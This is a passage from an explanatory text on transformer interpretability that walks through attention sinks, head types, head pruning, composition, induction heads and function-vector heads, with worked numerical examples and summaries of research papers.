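The test can fail for individual tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Attending to A changes their logits by −1 and +3, and attending to B changes them by −2 and +4. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A makes A less likely. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, not as proof. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying only in a looser sense.

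The tables also show a systematic error. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The source is "keep" in both cases, so the OV circuit supplies the same vector, which raises "mind" and "bay" together. If the head adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay" at full weight, and "in" attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, then "mind" gains 2 after "in" and "bay" gains 1.5. With a weight of 0.4 from "at", they gain 1.6 and 1.2. The head can't raise the right word in either phrase without also raising the wrong one. Other parts of the model can partly correct this. For example, the direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind but didn't measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

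"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the one-layer model as fully understood only in the sense that one can understand a huge linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. A single weight by itself is little evidence of how important a pattern is, because a head may give a useful pattern a weight of zero when another head already covers it.

### High weight, small effect

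Each source contributes its attention weight times the vector W_OV xⱼ. Because this vector can be tiny, attention weights don't reliably rank which words mattered, although people often read them that way. If the value of "Mary" in the table were (0, 0.1), "Mary" would still get 77% of the weight, but its contribution would be less than a third as long as that of "to", which gets 19%. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

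Length can mislead too, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction in question. Direct logit attribution solves this for one head by splitting its contribution among the sources:

contribution of source j = A(i, j) · (W_OV xⱼ · d) ÷ s

As in the previous section, d is the difference between two unembedding columns and s is the final standard deviation. With d = (1, 1) and s = 1, "Mary" contributes 1.54 and "gave" contributes −0.09. "To" gets four times the weight of "gave" but contributes nothing, because the two entries of its vector cancel.

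### Attention sinks

Many heads normally put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is, and this weight has little effect. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high weight but contributes little.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, maths problems and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Heads of this kind would mostly attend to "When" in the sentence about Mary and John, although that word contains no information about which name to choose. Larger models can have stronger sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to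 the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to carry over still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a small value vector changes the output least. Barbero and colleagues found a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special marker that begins every text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker has the smallest.

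*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this idea into a proof for a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a one-layer softmax model put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position without a trigger. To output zero there, W_OV would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing, but then the model couldn't output their average at the trigger. The model must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem only guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one such position. A head that replaces the softmax with a function that lets every weight be zero can solve the task without a sink.

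The proof shows that doing nothing can require a sink, but it covers only attention-only models on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish that every sink in a real model serves this purpose. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a wider benefit, because putting weight on a sink slows the mixing of information between positions. Over many layers, that mixing could make the vectors at different positions too similar. They trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens but strong ones with longer contexts, as their account predicts.

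Their test on Gemma 7B is harder to interpret, because removing the opening marker may harm a model in other ways. When they removed it, changing a single word disturbed the vectors at other positions much more. They had trained one of their own models with the marker always in first place. Without the marker, that model's sink disappeared, and the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

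Sun and colleagues offer another account, in which sinks bias some heads towards nearby words. They also suppressed the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. So good prediction doesn't require sinks, even if ordinary training reliably produces them.

The causal mask partly explains why the sink is usually the first token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never mixes with other tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that this lack of mixing, rather than rotary embeddings, creates the sink. Tests on text that repeated one word many times and included a single different word supported this clearly in two Llama models and Qwen2-7B, and more weakly in Mistral-7B. In Pythia-1B, the first token hardly became a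 sink, but the different word and the one after it got less attention than the repeated ones.

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how the sink arises in GPT-2 small. The model adds a fixed bias vector to every query, and the dot product of this bias with a source's key raises that source's score by the same amount for every destination. The first MLP layer turns the position vector for position 1 into extreme values in three of the 768 entries, and W_K turns these into a key that matches the query bias in most heads. Setting the query biases to zero reduced the average weight on position 1 from 56% to 25%. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 2%, but erasing the first word's embedding had no effect, so the sink in GPT-2 depends on the position and not on the word. Other models have sinks without query biases, position vectors or MLPs, so they must produce them differently.

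Some designs let a head contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. In 2023, Miller proposed adding a constant to the softmax denominator, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). With a constant of 1, a head whose scores are all −5 would give each source a weight below 0.7%, however few sources there are. Gated attention instead multiplies the head's output by a number that depends on the input and can be close to zero.

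### A position is more than its token

In the first layer, the vector at the second "John" contains only that token and its position. By a middle layer, earlier heads and MLPs have added to it. A head that attends to the second "John" may be reading the name, a signal that the name has occurred before, or something about "Mary" that an earlier head moved there. The attention weight is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to split the vector, xⱼ, into what each earlier component wrote and check which part passes through W_OV. The two vectors in the QK score can be split the same way, and later work does this with features instead of components.

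### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights don't show why a model made a prediction. They tested recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word and had one attention layer on top. The weights often correlated poorly with gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a tiny change in a word's vector. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost the same. They reasoned that neither set of weights explains the prediction if both fit it.

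Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Instead, they trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights, then used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word alone. The original weights helped this network more, which suggests that they contain information about the words. On some of the datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as the original, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be the only correct one or just a plausible one.

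The split into QK and OV circuits helps explain why different attention weights can give the same prediction. If all three values in the worked example were (1, 1), every attention pattern would produce the same output. Something similar may have happened in Jain and Wallace's models, because a recurrent network spreads information about the whole text over all positions before it reaches the attention layer. Jain and Wallace were right about raw weights, which are only half of the calculation. The weights and the OV circuit together give exactly what each source added to the head's output.

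Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction for attention-only models. They consider attention patterns easy to interpret when heads act independently, but misleading when one head relies on another's output. They also give a reason to distrust gradients as the standard of comparison. The sensitivity of a weight A to its own score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when A is 0.99. A gradient can therefore understate the importance of the information that made a head attend almost exclusively to one token.

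## How parallel heads attend to several places at once

A head can attend to several positions at once, but it combines their information into one weighted sum before writing to the residual stream. This is a problem when a prediction depends on two pieces of information from different positions.

Suppose that in the sentences "Mary thanked John" and "John thanked Mary", "Mary" supplies the vector (2, 0) and "John" supplies (0, 2), and that the residual stream has four entries. A single head could give each name a weight of 0.5 and write to the first two entries. With two heads, head A could instead attend to the name before the verb and write to the first two entries, while head B attends to the name after the verb and writes to the last two.

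| Sentence | One head, weight split equally | Heads A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary thanked John" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| "John thanked Mary" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) |

With two heads, a later component can read who was thanked from the last two entries. The single head writes the same vector for both sentences, so no later component can recover the difference from its output. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would preserve some information about the order, giving (1.4, 0.6) for one sentence and (0.6, 1.4) for the other, but only by making one name weaker. Real value vectors are longer, with 64 entries in GPT-2 small, so a blend often still shows which names went into it. But the head has only one OV circuit, so it can't write the two names to different places.

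Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap, because each head uses so few dimensions. But the 144 heads in GPT-2 small can't all have separate subspaces, since twelve heads with 64 dimensions each would already fill the model's 768 dimensions.

Having more heads doesn't require more parameters if each head is smaller. Twelve heads with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers have as many parameters in total as one head with 768, but each can carry less information. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, says the transformer's inventors argued that several heads let the model attend to information from different subspaces. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reports that the inventors' translation model scored almost one BLEU point higher with eight heads than a model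 of the same size with one head. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Why the outputs of heads add up

Let r₁ to r₁₂ be the heads' weighted sums of values, and W the single output matrix that program code applies to all of them joined together. To see why this is the same as adding independent heads, cut W into twelve blocks of 64 columns each. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means multiplying each column by one entry of the vector and adding the results. Grouping that sum by block gives

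W · (r₁, r₂, …, r₁₂) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂

and Wₕ is the matrix called W_O in the formulas for a single head. For a small check, let two heads produce (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have the rows (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The joined vector gives (11, 5). Separately, the first block gives (1, 2) and the second gives (10, 3), which also add up to (11, 5).

All heads in a layer take the same vectors as input, and none uses another's output, so removing one head doesn't change what the others in that layer compute.

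### Four kinds of head

Researchers name heads after what they attend to or what they write. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found signs of all four kinds of head below in GPT-2 small.

| Kind | Attends to | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before | Copies information about that token | From "gave" to the second "John" |
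| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | Marks the current token as a repeat | From the second "John" to the first |
| Successor | An item in an ordered series | Makes the next item more likely | "Monday" raises "Tuesday" |
| Copy-suppressing | A token in the text that earlier layers already predict | Makes that token less likely | "All's fair in love and" lowers "love" |

Previous-token heads are easy to detect from attention patterns alone. Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In their translation models, that position was always next to the current token, and the largest weight in these heads averaged more than 0.8.

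In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues used the OV circuit to detect successor heads. They passed a token such as "Monday" through the embedding, the first MLP layer, one head's W_OV and the unembedding, and counted a success if "Tuesday" got a higher logit than any other day. A head qualified if it succeeded on more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

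These heads partly rely on a shared code for the last digit. A linear classifier trained only on numbers gave the right last digit for the position of 94 out of 102 other items, such as 2 for "February". When the researchers removed the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B favoured "eighth". This edit failed for days and letters. It also usually failed when the new digit was smaller than the old one, because the head favours larger items in general, which the digit code doesn't capture.

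*Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), gives the most complete description of any head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. The head's weights fit this account. For 96% of the vocabulary, a query built from a token's unembedding column matches that same token's key better than any other. For 85%, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

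The researchers then removed everything the head does except this mechanism. On ordinary web text, the mechanism alone preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities. It also explains why heads of this kind make the right answer less likely in the sentence about Mary and John. Other heads strongly predict "Mary", which is already in the text, and this combination triggers the suppression.

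### Counting characters with several heads

Heads can also work together to compute a single quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to work out how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits, but its input is a list of token numbers that doesn't include the tokens' lengths. By the third line of a text, it usually broke lines in the right places for every width the researchers tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

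Researchers averaged the residual vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisted curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. If the counts lay along a straight line from the origin, the model could distinguish 41 from 42 only by the vector's length, and high counts would need extremely long vectors. On a curve, neighbouring counts have different directions, and normalisation preserves direction.

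For the first s tokens after a newline, each counting head in the first layer attends only to that newline. After that, it spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. A token averages about four characters, so the head writes an estimate of roughly 4s characters while it attends to the newline, and roughly 4(s + r) once the newline is out of range. It also corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. With s = 4 and r = 8, its two estimates would be 16 and 48 characters.

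That would be a crude count, but the heads switch at different points in the line. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and their sum forms the curve. One head couldn't produce the curve alone, because its output is a linear function of a weighted average of its inputs and can't be more curved than they are. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads over the first two layers account for 97%.

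Later heads compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width, which the model stores at newline tokens. The model represents each quantity along a curve, and the heads' QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count gets a high score with a width slightly above it. These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. But one head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the layer have different offsets, and their outputs vary most where the first head's output is ambiguous, so the sum of all three distinguishes all the relevant distances to the end of the line.

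The counting directions also affect the prediction. Removing them worsened predictions much more when the next token was a newline than when it was another token, and replacing the count at the end of a line changed whether the model broke the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* later applied the same test to open-weight models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

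Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the output of git, a tool that tracks changes to code, some of these heads attend from a newline to the string "@@", where a new count may have to start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly came from code.

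### Whether a head has one job

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on the outputs of each attention layer. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads.

The estimate depends on the researchers' judgement of which features are related, so they tested head 2 in layer 10 without the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. They removed each head in the layer in turn, and performance on both tasks fell most when they removed this one.

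Successor heads can have several uses too. The one in Pythia-1.4B also helps with acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". In a random sample of text, succession accounted for 38% of the head's improvement to predictions, while 29% came from cases that fitted none of the four behaviours Gould and colleagues defined.

Counting the labels given to heads can overstate how many different jobs they do. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested the heads of BERT, a 2018 Google model, separately for several roles. On average, 71% of the heads classed as attending to grammatically related words were also classed as attending to nearby words. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so both labels can describe the same behaviour.

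*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining heads on varied text. One example is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. It attends from each newline to an earlier one, but it also does two unrelated things. It attends from "776" back to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, as it does other years from 1000 to 1999, and it attends between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

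The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. When they tried every year in a fixed sentence, they found something that neither this plot nor the attention patterns had revealed: the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. A description like "joins the two parts of a year" would fit every example from 1776 to 1986 but not 1987.

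A second head from the same model has the opposite problem. Researchers first noticed it because it selects the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. In other texts, it attends to something the model has marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue, and copies it. These cases involve different features, but the head's key matrix maps their directions close together, and its outputs form no separate clusters. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one broad function, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

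*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in small EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Modifying certain individual heads improved translation for several unrelated language phenomena. The paper calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs may share a component.

In a third case from *HeadVis*, a head attends between places, people and teams, often to the one that doesn't belong. This simple rule works well on artificial sentences but only partly on real text. The researchers generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one isn't. An example of this form would be "Paris, Lyon, Osaka, Nice and Lille are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other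 four, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

The QK circuit explains this. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The circuit therefore suppresses attention to members of the same set, which gives the outsider relatively more weight.

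Many real examples fit the rule less well. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But when they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median weight was only 0.27, so the rule doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

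### One job spread over several heads

A layer may also need more ways of moving information than it has heads. It could then build each one from a combination of heads and use each head in many combinations, which researchers call attention superposition. Luger and colleagues show that a single head can have several jobs even without superposition. A head can keep its jobs separate because it can write in many directions and use different ones for different jobs. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

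The main evidence for attention superposition comes from preliminary experiments by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of the substitute's 100,000 features moved information using its own mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature could use only one head's pattern. That version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to copy the layer equally well, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

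The spread may extend across layers too. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer alone. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined.

Jermyn and colleagues call the comparison with single heads a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition, but their method can't distinguish superposition from heads working together in ordinary ways. The heads that count characters would also look worse if each feature could use only one of them, but Luger and colleagues don't count them as superposition because each is understandable on its own. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together.

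### Removing heads

If several heads share a job, a model may work without some of them. Voita and colleagues tested this on a translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a number and continued training with a penalty that pushed as many of these numbers as possible to zero. Removing 38 heads lowered the English-to-Russian score by only 0.15 BLEU on one dataset. On film subtitles, keeping only four heads lowered it by 0.25 BLEU. The last heads to be removed were those that attended to neighbouring or grammatically related words.

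Michel, Levy and Neubig also found in 2019 that trained models could lose many heads without much harm, in a paper titled *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*

The removed heads may still have done useful work, despite these results. In the experiment by Voita and colleagues, the remaining heads in the encoder could take over some of their work as training continued. The extra heads also seem to have helped the model learn, because models trained from the start with the smaller number scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU lower. An average translation score can hide damage to rare cases. In language models, later heads sometimes compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, so even a test without retraining can underestimate what a head contributes.

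Heads that look redundant can differ. Two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small both find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Kissane and colleagues showed that head 5 does this after a single matching token, while head 1 mostly does it only after at least two tokens in a row match. When they broke the longer match in real texts, head 1's average attention weight on the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5's was still 0.43.

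Some overlap in what heads do comes from the architecture. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of several models for relations such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. In Llama 3.1 models, where groups of heads share keys and values, heads in the same group often implemented the same relations.

### Whether heads are the right unit

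Most named heads do more than their names suggest, which makes a list of heads a questionable explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with many functions disrupts all of them at once, so the test shows that the head matters but not which of its functions was responsible. Narrow prompts reduce this problem, because a sentence without digits or web addresses can't depend on a head's ability to copy digits or complete addresses. But the result then applies only to that kind of prompt.

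Studying features within an attention layer's output can reveal details that researchers miss when they analyze whole heads. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that certain heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they couldn't say what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 5 that depend on whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

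They checked this by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from altered sentences. One set of sentences had different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

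The available substitutes for heads also have problems. Methods such as sparse autoencoders give each feature a single direction to write in. They therefore split a head that copies any token into hundreds of features, such as one for copying "board", even though a single rule describes them all. The answer-selection head may also need many directions for one behaviour.

Most of these methods also take the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from features that each have one query direction and one key direction, but couldn't do so accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Luger and colleagues expect that better units than heads exist, and they study heads as a stand-in until someone finds them.

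For now, heads also have the advantage of being exact, because their outputs add up to the layer's output. Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 small only approximate that output. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept between 76% and 99% of that output's predictive benefit, depending on the layer.

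## How heads in successive layers connect distant text

Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, but a head in a later layer reads everything that earlier heads have added to the residual stream. Researchers call it composition when a later head uses what an earlier one wrote. Composition allows a two-layer model to follow rules that a one-layer model can't, however many heads the one-layer model has.

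### Three kinds of composition

A head multiplies residual vectors by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so an earlier head's output can affect it in three ways:

- *Q-composition*: the earlier head's output changes the query at the destination, and so changes which sources match it.
- *K-composition*: the earlier head's output changes the key at a source, which makes that source match better or worse.
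- *V-composition*: the earlier head's output changes the value at a source, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head brought there.

V-composition is the simplest, because copying something twice is still copying. Suppose that an earlier head gives position 2 a weight of 0.8 at position 10, and a later head gives position 10 a weight of 0.5 at position 14. Ignoring normalisation, position 14 then receives this vector by way of position 10:

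0.5 × 0.8 × W_OV(later) · W_OV(earlier) · x₂

A single head with an attention weight of 0.4 and an OV circuit equal to the product of the two matrices would produce the same vector. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way, because they change where the later head attends.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, they multiply the matrix with which the earlier head writes by the matrix with which the later head reads. For K-composition the measure is

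‖W_QK(later) · W_OV(earlier)‖ ÷ (‖W_QK(later)‖ · ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the later head reads only directions that the earlier head never writes to, the result is zero. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they found significant composition of only one kind: K-composition between a single first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. (A software bug affected the figure for these measurements, and they later published a corrected one.) Most other second-layer heads behaved like those of a one-layer model. Removing every V-composition route from the calculation made this model's predictions only slightly worse, though they caution that V-composition may matter more in larger models.

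### An induction head, step by step

The heads that used K-composition were induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text "When Mary Jones left, Mary", it makes "Jones" more likely as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this for arbitrary names. A head at the second "Mary" can attend to the first "Mary", but the vector there contains no information about the word that followed. The head can also attend to "Jones", but the key of "Jones" doesn't depend on the word before it, so the score is high only if training made it high for the pair "Mary" and "Jones".

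With two layers, the model can solve the problem in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token into the residual stream of the next position. This leaves a mark at "Jones" meaning "the previous token was Mary".
2. The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from these marks and its query from the current token. At the second "Mary", the query matches the key at "Jones".
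3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token at the attended position, not the mark, and raises the logit of "Jones".

The scores in the following table are invented, and each word counts as one token. The mark for "When" is "When" itself because the first position can attend only to itself.

| Position | Token | Mark | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "When" | "When" | 0 | 0.017 |
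| 2 | "Mary" | "When" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | "Jones" | "Mary" | 4 | 0.916 |
| 4 | "left" | "Jones" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | "," | "left" | 0 | 0.017 |
| 6 | "Mary" | "," | 0 | 0.017 |

If the head adds 5 to a token's logit at full weight, "Jones" gains 4.58. "Mary" gains 0.17 from its two positions, and each of the other tokens gains 0.08.

These steps do not depend on which tokens "Mary" and "Jones" are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by showing that induction heads still attended to the right positions in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is useless. When a token has no earlier copy, these heads attend to the first position and have little effect.

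GPT-2 seems to have a second method, which uses Q-composition. An earlier head attends from position 6 to the first "Mary", at position 2, and copies that token's position vector. The induction head turns this into a query for position 3. The method needs position vectors in the residual stream, so models that use only rotary embeddings can't use it.

### Evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

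In-context learning is a model's ability to predict a text better after reading more of it, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most of this improvement, even in large models. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and saved copies of each one during training. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

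They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token.) In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the typical probability of the right token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed at the same time, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although the description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. The ordinary one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

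The two changes could have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new kⱼ = a · kⱼ + (1 − a) · kⱼ₋₁

where training sets a separately for each head. This does the previous-token head's work, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now learned in context, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than before. The result shows that this ability to match on the previous token is enough to produce the jump, at least in small models.

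Removing heads gave the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing them reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs too, but in-context learning in those models may also depend on interactions between heads and MLPs, which makes each head's contribution harder to measure.

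Olsson and colleagues had no such tests for their large models. They had only about 15 saved copies of each, too few to date the changes precisely, and they describe this evidence as correlational. The main alternative they consider is that many kinds of composition become possible at the same time, and that the other kinds together matter more than induction in large models.

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token tests and also did something more abstract. One attended to the corresponding word in a translation between English, French and German. Another, given lists that labelled each pair of words by category, such as month and animal, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases show that induction heads can do more than repeat text, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning these heads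 produce.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyzed how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the head's appearance. The training time needed for the head to form grew with the square of the context length.

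### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should continue with "late". An induction head that copies literally helps little here, because "late" doesn't occur in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. They scored each head by how much this replacement helped the model give the right answer.

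The researchers tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were related, with the top function-vector heads in most models ranking at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. The researchers therefore kept the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and kept the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

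In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy on such tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

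Yin and Steinhardt make a convincing case that learning from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads in these models. Their test provides less evidence about whether induction heads were needed for function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, but accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming during training, which they leave to future work.

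### Fuzzy induction

An induction head can match different tokens that share a property, because its keys and queries can contain anything that earlier layers have written. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before.

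They split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit read the line break and made another one more likely, so only the QK circuit is fuzzy. A later section traces the features in a more literal case, the name "Aunt Sally".

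Other heads in the model match words across languages, antonyms with each other, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads in the model's early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. A search that looks only for repeated tokens can miss the heads that match loosely.

The text about Zambia from the previous section, where "Ivory" attended to an unrelated "a", shows K-composition in the same model. Luger and colleagues found the earlier head responsible by looking for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of the Zambian charity and the only earlier word linked to the country. The earlier head's OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head's key reads, which explains the attention to "a" in a way that the tokens alone could not.

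### Retrieval heads

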